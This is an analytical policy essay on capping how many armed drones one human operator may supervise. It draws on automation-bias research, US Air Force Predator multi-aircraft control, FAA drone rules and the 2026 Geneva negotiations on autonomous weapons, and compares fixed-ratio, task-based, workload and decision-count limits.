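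This is evidence for consent in small groups of drones, but weaker evidence for groups of twenty, because each additional drone brings more proposals to approve. *Automation Architecture* warns that consent can overload an operator who has several drones, and reports that performance under consent dropped sharply in other experiments as workload increased. It also cites an experiment in which management by exception improved performance at scheduling and carrying out tasks. Consent could therefore be the better procedure with four drones but slow the operator down with twenty. Being slower would not make it worse at preventing mistaken attacks, though preventing them may count for little in a performance score.

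Consent also works only if operators check the proposals. In the experiment on combat aircraft, automation bias led operators to accept proposals automatically. *Automation Architecture* cites laboratory evidence that people tend to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable.

Automation bias can make an operator's capacity look much greater than it is. Suppose the software is right about 95 percent of its proposals, and the operator with twenty drones approves all 40 proposals in an hour after five seconds each. Two of the approvals are wrong, but the operator's utilization is only 5.6 percent. Anyone who took the time per judgment from a log of operators like this and put it into the formula would conclude that one person could handle 252 drones. Testers could check whether operators were really judging by slipping in proposals they knew to be wrong and counting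 how many the operators rejected with five, ten and twenty drones.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to *Automation Architecture*, the system was operating under management by exception, and its operators had about 15 seconds to veto an attack. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators admitted they lacked training in such a complex system. Automation bias was probably not the only cause, since someone who doesn't understand a display may accept the computer's answer for lack of better information. Giving each operator fewer targets would help with a shortage of time, but it would not correct a misleading display.

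### Deliberate and automatic reasoning

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, explains in *Staying in the Loop* (2016) why a few seconds may not be enough to judge a target. He draws on psychologists' distinction between automatic reasoning, which is fast and takes little effort, and deliberate reasoning, which is slow and needs attention and memory that stress and other tasks use up. Automatic reasoning works well for routine actions, but it tends to suppress doubt, favor what a person already believes and ignore missing evidence. An operator with five seconds to respond to a vehicle labeled "enemy" is likely to look for signs that the label is right, and unlikely to ask what the camera can't see. Sharkey considers a short veto period unacceptable because he thinks human control requires time to deliberate about the target.

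Experienced people can make good decisions quickly. A soldier who has seen thousands of images of tanks may recognize one in a second, and more time might not improve the decision. The danger is in cases that only look routine, such as a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. An operator needs some spare time to notice that a case is unusual, even if most cases are simple.

Existing weapons offer some support for Sharkey. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cataloged 28 air-defense systems and examined failures in which four systems brought down civilian or friendly military aircraft. They conclude that the speed of these systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on operators can prevent people from exercising deliberate control. In their view, an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and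 be able to scrutinize the system's choice rather than trust it too much. An operator can learn how the system works before the mission, but understanding the situation and scrutinizing the choice take time whenever a drone finds a possible target, because both differ from one target to the next.

Bode and Watts support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their cases come from air defence, where a missile battery may have seconds to stop an incoming attack, whereas a drone on patrol can often circle while its operator decides. The cases are most comparable to a drone attack in which many targets appear at once.

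One reply to Sharkey is that people can deliberate before launch. According to MilitarySpot, the US Air Force does this for what it calls deliberate strikes. Staff nominate each target, vet it and pass it through the command center for air operations. Several people can work on one target for days without taking any of the operator's time during the flight.

Judging the targets before launch could make the attack by ten drones manageable. If staff have already established that each target is an ammunition bunker, the operator may only need to check that nobody has walked up to it. At ten seconds per check, checking ten bunkers takes 100 seconds, which just fits into two minutes. For targets like these, one person could responsibly supervise far more attacks than if each attack required a 90-second judgment.

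Having staff vet targets in advance works as long as the facts behind their judgment stay true until the weapon hits. They probably will for a bunker, but a truck that carried soldiers this morning may carry refugees by the afternoon. If nobody has found the target yet, staff can approve only an area and a description, and whether that is enough depends on what else might be there. A description may exclude nearly everyone who should be spared in a front-line trench that civilians left long ago, but it probably won't in an inhabited town.

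Bode and Watts consider control at the point of use decisive, and give less weight to control at earlier stages such as research and development. Vetting a named target the day before a strike is much closer to the point of use than designing the software, so it may count as control under their argument. But their argument also suggests that someone should be able to notice if the situation changes after the vetting and stop the attack.

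### What the US Air Force did with its Predators

About twenty years ago, the US Air Force encountered the difference between moving drones and attacking with them. Each of its MQ-1 Predators carried Hellfire missiles and normally had its own pilot. In March 2006, the service flew its first mission over Iraq with Multi-Aircraft Control, a system that let one pilot fly up to four Predators (Dumboski, 2006, *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*). Pilots began with one or two aircraft, had moved up to three by July, and expected to reach four by the end of their training in January 2007.

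The designers intended the pilot to control four armed Predators but attack with only one at a time, while the other three flew near stationary targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strike Predators Now Fly in Fours* describes the same arrangement, with the other three aircraft orbiting. Dumboski describes this arrangement as the purpose of the system but doesn't report any strike that a pilot carried out that way.

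Three years later, each crew was still flying a single Predator, according to General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff. He called this a "very Neanderthal way of operating" and thought one crew could handle more (SatNews, 2009). The Air Force was short about 100 pilots for its larger drones and expected multi-aircraft control to help overcome its staffing problems, according to its *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009).

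For *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (2011), McGrogan and Schneider interviewed ten experienced Predator pilots from the North Dakota Air National Guard, some of whom were proficient with a prototype station for controlling several aircraft. The pilots said that long stretches of travel and routine surveillance left time for more than one aircraft. But a strike took a pilot's entire attention, as did an emergency or a fast-changing surveillance task, such as following a vehicle out of a compound. These situations could arise without warning.

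The draft plans for multi-aircraft control therefore excluded strikes. One pilot could move several Predators, but a pilot carrying out an attack would fly only one. The prototype station had a second pilot's seat so that an on-call pilot could take over one or more aircraft in an emergency or a fast-changing situation.

The main reason for the exclusion was the danger of a live weapon. McGrogan and Schneider argued that it could kill friendly troops or civilians, which made "any level of multitasking an unacceptable risk." In their computer model, a strike was less demanding than a fast-changing surveillance task. A workload limit alone would not prevent such multitasking, because a pilot could launch a missile while flying another aircraft and still be well below the limit.

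The model calculated the pilot's workload from minute to minute, and McGrogan and Schneider counted any score above 60 as overload. A pilot with one aircraft was overloaded 9.5 percent of the time during a long, fast-changing surveillance mission. With four aircraft on quiet missions, the pilot was overloaded 21 percent of the time. When one of the four had a fast-changing task, the pilot was overloaded most of the time, and some peaks reached five times the overload level.

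Much of the workload came from talking and typing. Predator pilots exchanged messages with the troops they supported, intelligence analysts, air traffic controllers and others, and these messages became more frequent when something was happening. In the model, the pilot dealt with every task as it came up, whereas real pilots postponed some tasks and passed others to their crew. The model therefore probably exaggerated the peaks in workload. The interviews are better evidence that a strike needs a pilot's full attention, although the ten people interviewed were used to flying one aircraft at a time.

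The plan would have saved fewer people than the ratio suggests. Each Predator still needed its own sensor operator and its own intelligence coordinator, so a crew for four aircraft would have shrunk from twelve people to nine. The savings in pilots were also limited, because an aircraft on a fast-changing mission needed a pilot to itself:

| Aircraft per pilot on quiet missions | Pilots saved if every pilot always had that many | Pilots saved in McGrogan and Schneider's calculation |
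|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 67% |

Later systems kept the division between routine flying and attacks. In August 2019, General Atomics, which makes the Predator and the Reaper, demonstrated a new system for flying several Reapers during travel and routine surveillance. A company director told Host (2019) that an earlier multi-aircraft system had not been adopted. With the new system, the pilot could hand over an aircraft that had to carry out a strike, according to a company statement in UAS Vision. Air Force Special Operations Command also wants its crews to be able to fly several Reapers and other uncrewed aircraft with less equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

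Handing an aircraft to another pilot works when strikes are rare and a spare pilot is available. The new pilot has to catch up on what the aircraft's sensors have shown, and a fleeting target may be gone by then. If ten drones had to attack at once and each needed a pilot's full attention, the force would need ten pilots, even if fewer could fly the drones there.

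## Numerical limits on supervision in civil rules

The Air Force planners who kept strikes out of multi-aircraft control were limiting their own service, whereas civil regulators set limits for others. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricts how many drones one person may fly, and regulators elsewhere set minimum staffing for driverless taxis and nuclear reactors. These regulators had to decide what to count, where to set the limit, how to check it and when to allow more. Anyone drafting a cap on armed drones would face the same practical questions.

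### One person, one small drone

The FAA's rules for civil drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) forbid a person to fly, command or act as a lookout for more than one drone at the same time (section 107.35). The limit was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Part 107*, the government's online text of the rules. It doesn't bind the armed forces because it covers only civil drones.

The FAA's limit of one small drone per person avoids several of the counting problems that make military ratios hard to compare. It applies at every moment, not on average, and makes no allowance for software. Rupprecht Law, a legal practice that advises drone users, quotes FAA guidance that automation doesn't allow a person to operate more than one small drone at once. A company can't get around the limit by naming a separate pilot for each drone if those pilots have no controls, because every pilot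 in command must be able to direct the aircraft.

The limit of one drone is consistent with related rules, which require a pilot or lookout to see the drone with unaided eyes throughout the flight, know its position and direction, and watch for other aircraft. A person could hardly do that for two drones flying in different directions. But the same limit applies to hand-flown drones and to automated drones on simple routes, which may need much less attention, so it is better understood as a cautious starting point than as an estimate of how many drones a person can supervise.

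Compliance is fairly easy to check. Pilots must show their certificates to the FAA or the police on request, and must let the FAA inspect or test both the drone and the pilot. Since the people responsible must be close enough to see their drone, an officer who notices two drones overhead can look for two pilots nearby. Pilots must also report a flight within ten days if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The FAA can therefore learn of some violations that no inspector saw, but it may never find out about a person who flies two drones without an accident.

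A pilot may depart from any of these rules as far as necessary to deal with an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, but must explain the departure in writing if the FAA asks. This exception does little harm in civil aviation, where most flights have no emergency. In combat, jamming or gunfire could create an emergency on almost every mission, so a cap on armed drones with the same exception might seldom apply when it was most needed.

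### How the FAA allows more

A person who wants to fly several drones can apply for a waiver. The applicant has to describe the operation completely and justify the claim that it will be safe. If the FAA grants the waiver, it can attach conditions.

The FAA has written a sample application for flying four octocopters of the same make and model. Rupprecht Law warns that the sample deals with the hazards of only one scenario, and says it has obtained waivers for light shows and crop spraying. A light show can take place over ground the organizers have closed to the public, so permission to fly dozens of drones there is little evidence that the same person could fly even three over a busy street. The waiver system handles this difference well because each waiver covers a particular operation.

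The applicant also bears the burden of proof, so the limit stays at one if the evidence is poor. This would matter for armed drones because research on how many one operator can supervise leaves so much uncertain. That uncertainty would keep the number down under a low default with waivers, whereas a rule that allowed any ratio until someone proved it unsafe would let a military keep adding drones while researchers argued about the threshold.

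But waivers take time, and an armed force that updates its software every few weeks might need a new waiver for each update. Commanders would press for waivers that covered many missions. If the reviewers granted nearly every request, the low default limit would only add paperwork.

### A proposed limit without a number

The FAA has proposed a different approach for drones that fly out of their pilots' sight. Its draft rules, known as Part 108, would let companies routinely use drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) for work such as deliveries, crop spraying and surveying.

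The draft was not yet law in early December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on December 3 that the FAA had published it in August 2025 and had until December 7, 2026 to issue the final version. A White House office had been reviewing that version since July 10. The FAA had reopened public comments in January, but only on right of way and on equipment that makes aircraft visible to one another. It did not ask again how many drones a person may supervise.

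Under the draft rule for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), a "flight coordinator" would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. The draft sets no maximum number of drones per coordinator. According to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), proposed section 108.210(b) would bar a company from assigning a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. In its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the FAA says it would use case-by-case evaluations for plans to fly several drones.

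This standard can allow for better software, which section 107.35 cannot do without a waiver. It also covers emergencies, which fan-out does not. But the limit depends on which emergency a company has to plan for. Suppose again that each drone takes a minute to redirect and can circle safely for four minutes. If all the drones might lose satellite navigation together, the limit is four drones. If only half might lose it, the limit is eight. If only one drone is ever likely to have a problem, the coordinator could supervise dozens. All three figures are consistent with "safely manage," so whoever chose the emergency would in effect set the number.

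The fixed numbers in the draft limit the size of a company's fleet. Nilsson lists maximums from 1 to 100 active aircraft for different kinds of permit, and one kind has no limit. A company that wanted to exceed its maximum could apply for an operating certificate, which would bring closer oversight and require a safety management system. None of these rules sets the number of drones per coordinator. A company with 100 drones in the air could assign 20 coordinators to them or two, if it could show that they would manage safely.

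A coordinator's job would also differ from a traditional pilot's. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported complaints from drone companies that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and could not fly the aircraft by hand. The FAA would not require coordinators to hold a pilot certificate. Nilsson describes a shift of responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. That makes sense if the company decides how many drones each coordinator supervises, since an overloaded employee may not be able to refuse the assignment.

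An inspector could check some of this from records, because companies would have to record the time and duration of every flight and the names of the staff assigned to it. Suppose one coordinator's name appears on four half-hour flights that began at 10:00, 10:10, 10:20 and 10:35. The coordinator had at most three drones in the air at once, first at 10:25, for example, and again at 10:37. An inspector could calculate this peak for every coordinator on every day without watching any flights.

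The records would be less useful where several coordinators shared a pool of drones, because all their names might appear on every flight. They also wouldn't show whether a coordinator was watching the screen. Companies would have to report losses of control, unplanned landings and certain malfunctions, and the FAA could learn from these reports that it had approved too many drones per person. The equivalent for an armed drone would be a record of mistaken attacks and of proposals the operator approved without looking, both of which are much harder to detect than a crash.

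### What the research could support

The FAA commissioned research on whether it could relax the limit of one drone per pilot. ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the agency, presented the project's final report in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022, project A26). The report's first author, Julie Adams, later published the workload study of the OFFSET commanders.

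Adams and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers and found little that a regulator could use directly. Most of the experiments used simulators that did not model aircraft realistically. Group sizes ranged from two to twenty vehicles. Participants generally had no drone pilot's certificate or other aviation experience. Many researchers asked participants how hard they had worked or how much they trusted the automation, but very few counted collisions, lost drones or airspace violations. The reviewers found no field studies of people flying missions like the ones companies were planning.

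A person may feel comfortable supervising ten drones and still miss one that is about to hit something. Most of the studies did not measure how often that happens, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive a legal limit from them.

The project then developed two scenarios. In the first, one person in a climate-controlled room supervises up to 100 identical delivery drones. The researchers call this task *loosely coupled* because each drone has its own destination and doesn't need to coordinate with the others. In the second, up to 11 drones of different kinds work together to set controlled fires along a ridge, in rough terrain and difficult weather. This task is *tightly coupled* because the drones depend on one another.

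For the deliveries, the researchers focused on the flight between takeoff and delivery, and described 38 unexpected events and ten distractions that might affect the supervisor. They assumed predictable weather, reliable communication and surroundings that seldom changed. An armed mission over a battlefield would violate all three assumptions. It would usually be more like the fires on the ridge, since scouts and bombers depend on each other. The researchers gave that scenario about a ninth as many drones as the deliveries.

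The figures 100 and 11 are the sizes of the scenarios that the researchers explored with computer models of a supervisor, not findings about human capacity. The original plan included tests with people in a simulator, but a revision in September 2021 removed them and expanded the modeling. Models can show which events are likely to overload someone, and so which experiments are worth doing, but they can't establish that a real supervisor would cope. The report therefore leaves questions for the FAA to resolve before the agency can introduce substantial rules for one person supervising several drones.

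NASA has worked on the same problem, partly because companies hope that one person will eventually supervise several air taxis. NASA (2025) says that a small team of remote pilots might safely operate many aircraft at the same time if the aircraft become autonomous enough. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center worked with the Florida Institute of Technology to study how a supervisor would monitor the aircraft. They flew five drones simultaneously, with each supervisor watching one, and then ran simulations in which a supervisor watched several.

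According to Aerospace America, participants consistently told the researchers that they could not monitor several vehicles at once and would need automation to take over the routine work. The researchers also showed them still images of a display with ten vehicles, and they worried about the amount of information and expected to give much less attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface.

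Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the researchers' presentation, took this as the first practical indication of the right ratio, with trouble beginning above four. The evidence is weaker than she suggested, because participants gave opinions about a picture of ten vehicles and did not try to supervise ten. The results are also inconclusive for five or six. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said that the answer depends on what the operator has to do and that the results might not apply to other kinds of drone.

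The finding is more useful as a warning about approvals. If ten vehicles need a different display and way of working, a regulator can't approve ten based on good results with four. A supervisor with four might look at each aircraft in turn, while one with ten might wait for alarms. Supervision of ten would need a separate test, even if the software flying the aircraft had not changed.

The aircraft's locations matter too. Air traffic controllers handle 15 or more flights at once, but Lacher, quoted in Uncrewed Systems Technology, argues that this doesn't show a drone operator could do the same, because a controller is managing a single block of airspace. A pilot with aircraft in several places has to keep track of several situations. By the same reasoning, one operator might follow ten armed drones over a single valley more easily than four over four towns. A cap could limit the number of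 places as well as the number of drones.

In February 2026, a NASA-funded working group was still trying to find out how many aircraft one person can manage. Samantha Emerson of Aptima, the company leading the group, told DRONELIFE (2026) that the ideal ratio involves more than the number of aircraft. This complexity makes a case-by-case standard attractive to regulators, but it also means that companies will usually know far more about their own systems than the regulators who must approve them.

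### Robotaxis and reactors

China reportedly requires at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. An inspector with access to the control center could check compliance by counting the officers and cars.

The count would have to include only people on duty. Under a limit of three cars per officer, a company that could count every officer on its payroll, and whose officers worked three equal shifts around the clock, could assign nine cars to each officer at work. A military could likewise count a pool of trained operators, most of them off duty.

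The number three also can't simply carry over to drones. A taxi with a problem can often pull over and wait for help, but a small drone has to land before its battery runs out, and once an armed drone has started its dive, there may be no time to intervene. The acceptable ratio depends on what the machine does while it waits, so the same officer might safely supervise three taxis but only one attacking drone.

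US nuclear rules set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift, rather than a maximum number of reactors per operator. The minimum depends on how many reactors are running and how many control rooms they have. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, wanted a smaller crew to run several of them from one control room. It tested crews in a simulator, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the smaller crew.

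ASSURE's project lacked this kind of evidence. NuScale tested the whole crew, including how its members shared tasks, on the system for which it wanted permission. A simulator can also present accidents that are too rare or dangerous to stage. An armed force could test drone crews similarly, with jamming, several targets at once and some deliberately wrong proposals. If a crew approved the wrong proposals, the force would have to assign it fewer drones or change the procedure.

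A good result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. Reactor operators work at a fixed site and train for years on a design that changes slowly, while a drone crew may get new software and face a new enemy tactic in the same month. The testers would also have to guess what the enemy might do.

### Which parts depend on access

An armed force could adopt some of these features without an outside regulator. It could set a maximum number of drones per operator in its standing orders, apply it at all times, and have the control station refuse to connect another drone once an operator reached the limit. This lock would make accidental violations unlikely, but a commander with the authority to change the software could still bypass it, and a force short of operators would have a strong reason to do so.

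Exceptions to a military cap need approval from someone outside the unit. A company that wants a waiver has to persuade the FAA, which gains nothing if the company saves on pilots, but a commander who approves a higher ratio of drones to operators for their own troops is deciding their own request. An independent reviewer would need the results of failed trials as well as successful ones, and would have to see the actual control station, because the number of drones an operator can supervise depends on the display.

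Routine checks need even more access. A person on the ground can sometimes count the drones overhead, but can't see how many people are supervising them. To find that out, an inspector would have to compare the flight records, the duty roster and the control station's log. To check whether operators assessed the attacks they approved, the inspector would also need the images they saw and the time they spent on each attack. Militaries keep this material secret because it could reveal how their weapons find targets.

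Civil regulators can demand access because a company needs their permission to operate. A government could give a military inspectorate similar powers over its own forces, including the power to suspend a unit's permission to use a higher ratio. Persuading rival states to open their control rooms to each other would be much harder.

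## What weapons rules say about numbers, and the forms a cap could take

States have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. A group of government experts began 2026 with a draft that would have states limit what an autonomous weapon can target, where and for how long it can operate, and how many attacks it can make on its own. The draft doesn't limit how many weapons one person may supervise, so a cap would need a new rule, and whoever wrote it would first have to decide what to count.

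### What the Geneva draft would limit

*Rolling text* (2025) is a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), dated December 18, 2025. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. An *engagement* is one use of force against a target. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has set the target's parameters, for example by telling it to look for tanks.

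Under the December draft, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) need "context-appropriate human judgement and control." A person has to assess the legal obligations, and the weapon needs an off switch or a way to disable itself. States should also restrict the scale of an operation, including target types, duration, area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously." The group's 2023 report had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December draft gives no figure for any of its limits, so a commander could not tell from it whether six hours or six engagements would be too many.

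The limit on engagements also applies per weapon system, not per operator. If a state set the limit at five, an operator's twenty drones could make 100 attacks before a person had to decide anything again, provided each drone counted as a separate system. They could make only five if they formed a swarm that counted as one system. The draft allows either reading, because a system can combine "one or more weapons." Under both readings, the operator could take on a second group of drones without breaking the rule.

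### The dispute over the number of engagements

The group revised its text several times in 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a new version from June and a draft final report from July. That draft still mentioned the number of engagements when the last session opened on August 31. In a statement the next day, the campaign group Human Rights Watch asked states to keep that reference, along with limits on scale, type of target, time and space (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The statement included no request for a limit on the number of weapons per operator.

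During the session, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed wording that left out the number of engagements. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records the reactions. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Nigeria wanted the phrase back, as "a concrete and important operational safeguard." Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but thought naming the number explicitly would give more practical guidance. Norway described a limit on how many engagements a weapon could carry out before someone had to authorize it again.

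None of these speakers proposed a maximum number of drones per operator. Norway's idea came closest to a numerical cap, but Norway suggested no number, and the limit would again apply to the weapon. Restoring the phrase would not have created a cap either, because it had never come with a figure.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also wanted the phrase restored. It had published a working paper on the elements of a binding treaty three days before the session (ICRC, 2026). In the debate, its representative pointed out that the measures in the text set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or time, and argued that states therefore had no reason to make them optional. The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A farmhouse, by contrast, becomes a military target only if soldiers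 use it. Such a restriction could help an overloaded operator more than a limit on the number of drones, because a tank in an open field takes much less time to judge than a farmhouse.

Other states wanted looser wording. China found the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive and proposed keeping only the limit on types of targets. Israel regarded the measures as practical tools for particular circumstances, and Australia could not support wording that required them in every case. The United States wanted to keep limits on scale, duration and area as examples of ways to reduce the expected harm to civilians.

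The US Defense Department's own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, also sets no maximum number of weapons per operator. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match their intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. An official who thought one person could not exercise appropriate judgment over twenty drones could refuse to approve the system, but another official could approve it under the same standard.

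### Objections to constant human control

A ratio of drones to operators assumes that someone is supervising the drones. Several delegations objected to wording that might require supervision throughout an attack. Ireland had proposed that people should exercise judgment and then remain able to act on it "throughout the operation of the system."

Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which it said contradicts autonomy and would be impossible in practice. It gave the example of air defense, where a person may have only seconds to stop an incoming attack. Finland argued that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack, and that onboard software may be able to abort later than a person could. Israel argued that people can also exercise judgment when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan the mission and activate it. It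 opposed any suggestion that a person must make a separate determination for each use.

Singapore's objection is strong for air defense but much weaker for a drone that can circle for ten minutes while its operator studies a truck. Finland is right that control has to end at some point. A rule could require supervision only until the last moment when the operator can call off the attack, which for a small drone with a working radio link may be just before impact. Israel's argument is the most serious challenge to a cap. If judgment before launch is enough, nobody needs to supervise the drones afterward, so there is no ratio of drones to supervisors to limit.

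Norway answered that Ireland's wording did not require constant control. Norway read it to mean that when the law requires a judgment, someone must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that moment. It cited the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. The ICRC took a position in between, saying that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Sri Lanka opposed letting drones operate without continuous oversight and called the term "indirect" control a loophole.

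This dispute affects how a cap would have to be worded. Suppose the rule said only that no operator may supervise more than ten drones. A military could launch twenty with a list of permitted targets, disconnect the operator, and argue that nobody was supervising more than ten. The drones would then have less supervision than if one operator had watched all twenty, which the rule forbids. To prevent this, the rule would have to say that no drone may attack unless an operator within the limit is supervising it, which is close to what Singapore, Finland and Israel objected to.

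On September 3, the chair circulated a revised draft that added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors people should consider when they exercise judgment. According to that day's United Nations transcript, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots worried that states could now treat the control measures as an optional menu. Sri Lanka warned that the words could turn a legal duty into an operational preference. A force with one operator for a hundred drones might argue that closer attention to each target was not feasible, even though it had caused the shortage by buying more drones than it could staff.

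### What the November conference decided

The group adopted its final report on September 4, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A few hours earlier, Türkiye had put on record its understanding that the text's references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

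According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said at the same meeting that whether the text covers a system depends on what the system can do, not the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, the text would cover a swarm that can find and attack targets by itself, even when its operator approves every attack. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the system chooses. The text might therefore not cover an order to attack one column of tanks that staff had identified, but it would cover an order to attack any armored vehicle in a valley.

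The report recommended that the CCW's review conference in November endorse the text and decide how to continue. States disagreed about what to do next. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria regretted that important paragraphs had disappeared and called for treaty negotiations. Russia saw no need for additional restrictions and wanted to leave "specific forms and methods" of human control to each state. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report incomplete but sufficient as a basis for negotiations.

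Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats at the conference could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. They did agree to start developing rules, and gave experts two years to write them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). It is still undecided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

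A government could still propose a number during those two years, but the CCW group works by consensus, so every other government would have to accept it. That seems unlikely, given the opposition to much weaker wording. In March 2026, when over 70 states supported moving to negotiations, the United States refused even the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). A single state or a group of allies could adopt a cap much sooner.

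### What a cap could count

In the earlier example of one operator with twenty drones, judging 40 candidate targets at 90 seconds each takes the whole hour. A cap could limit the number of drones, the operator's utilization, the number of decisions per hour or the time for each decision, or it could vary the permitted number of drones with the task. If a rule limits only one of these quantities, a military can obey it and still overload the operator by changing another. The limits below are illustrations for comparing the five forms.

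### A fixed ratio

A fixed ratio limits how many drones an operator may supervise at any moment. With a limit of ten, the twenty drones need two operators. Each operator spends half an hour judging 20 candidates and has the other half hour for rerouting drones and answering messages.

A fixed number of drones per operator, like the American limit of one small civil drone per pilot, is the simplest cap to state and check. But it ignores how many candidate targets the drones flag. Such a cap could allow one operator to supervise ten drones over a crowded town, each flagging ten candidates an hour, which leaves 36 seconds for each judgment. The same cap could forbid supervising twenty drones over empty desert, even if they flag only two candidates an hour between them and these take three minutes in total to judge.

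A military could get around the limit by replacing twenty drones that carry one bomb each with ten that carry two. This would halve the number of drones per operator without changing the number of possible attacks. Counting weapons instead of drones would prevent this, but it would leave out unarmed scouts, which also need attention. A military could also seat a second person at the controls who never makes a decision. To discover this, an inspector would need the log of who approved what.

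### A ratio that varies with the task

A variable ratio lowers the limit on drones per operator as the work gets harder. For example, an operator might be allowed twenty drones while they fly to the area, ten while they search open country, three while they search a town, and one while it attacks. One person could then bring twenty drones to a town, but searching it with all of them would take seven operators. If ten of the drones attacked at once, each would need its own operator.

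The US Air Force's draft plans for its Predators worked roughly like this, with a pilot controlling several aircraft in transit but only one during a strike. This form also suits the many delegations in Geneva that insisted control should depend on context. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, warned against a single model of human control for all circumstances.

Its main weakness is that a drone can switch tasks in seconds, while a newly assigned operator may need much longer to learn the situation. The drone would have to wait for the operator, or the military would have to keep standby operators who were already watching. Otherwise every attack could comply with the ratio even if the person approving it knew almost nothing about the target.

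Someone also has to decide which category applies. A commander who is short of operators might classify the edge of a town as open country, or list drones as in transit while already using their cameras to search for targets. Drafters could make such misclassification harder by tying the categories to facts that the commander doesn't control during the mission. The limit for searching could apply whenever the drone's target-recognition software is on, and the limit for towns could follow a map that another office drew beforehand.

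### A workload limit

A workload limit would most likely cap the share of each hour that an operator is busy, regardless of the number of drones. With a limit of 70 percent, the twenty drones would need two operators. If better software halved the number of false alarms, each operator could supervise more drones under the same rule.

The effect of the limit depends on the period over which work is measured. Over an hour, the earlier burst of ten targets in two minutes is well within the limit. A 70 percent limit over any ten minutes allows seven minutes of work, enough for four judgments of 90 seconds, so it would rule out the burst. But it would also stop an operator from working steadily through eight routine cases after a quiet hour.

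A more serious problem is that careless operators look less busy, so the rule would allow them more drones. A commander would have a reason to prefer hasty operators, and operators would learn that checking thoroughly leaves their unit with fewer drones.

Testers could solve this by establishing how long a proper judgment takes and counting that time for every decision, however fast the operator was. With a standard time of 90 seconds, a workload limit of 70 percent would cap the operator at 28 decisions an hour.

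### A limit on attack decisions per hour

This cap limits how many proposed attacks one operator may judge in an hour. With a limit of 28, the operator of the twenty drones would reach it after about 42 minutes if the 40 candidates came at an even pace. Another operator would have to judge the other twelve candidates, or the drones would have to leave them alone.

A decision limit applies directly to the work that matters most for human control. It doesn't restrict the size of the fleet, so one operator could supervise 200 drones as long as the drones flagged no more than 28 candidates an hour in total. That workload might be reasonable for judging attacks, but the operator would also have to notice when one of the 200 had strayed or lost its link.

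The rule would have to count rejections as well as approvals. Otherwise an operator who rejected 30 proposals and approved ten would have used up only ten decisions after an hour of work. Under management by exception, the rule would also have to count every attack that the operator let through without responding, because an operator who did nothing would never reach a limit that counted only vetoes.

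A military could also bundle its decisions. One order to attack every vehicle in a valley might lead to 40 attacks but count as one decision. Norway's proposal addresses this problem by limiting the number of engagements for each authorization. On its own, that limit would not protect the operator. If each authorization covered five engagements, 40 targets would need eight authorizations, which would take 12 minutes at 90 seconds each, but nobody would have looked at the targets one by one. An operator who could give 28 such authorizations in an hour could be responsible for 140 attacks in that time. A cap on attack decisions therefore has to count targets, unless its drafters accept one judgment for a whole group.

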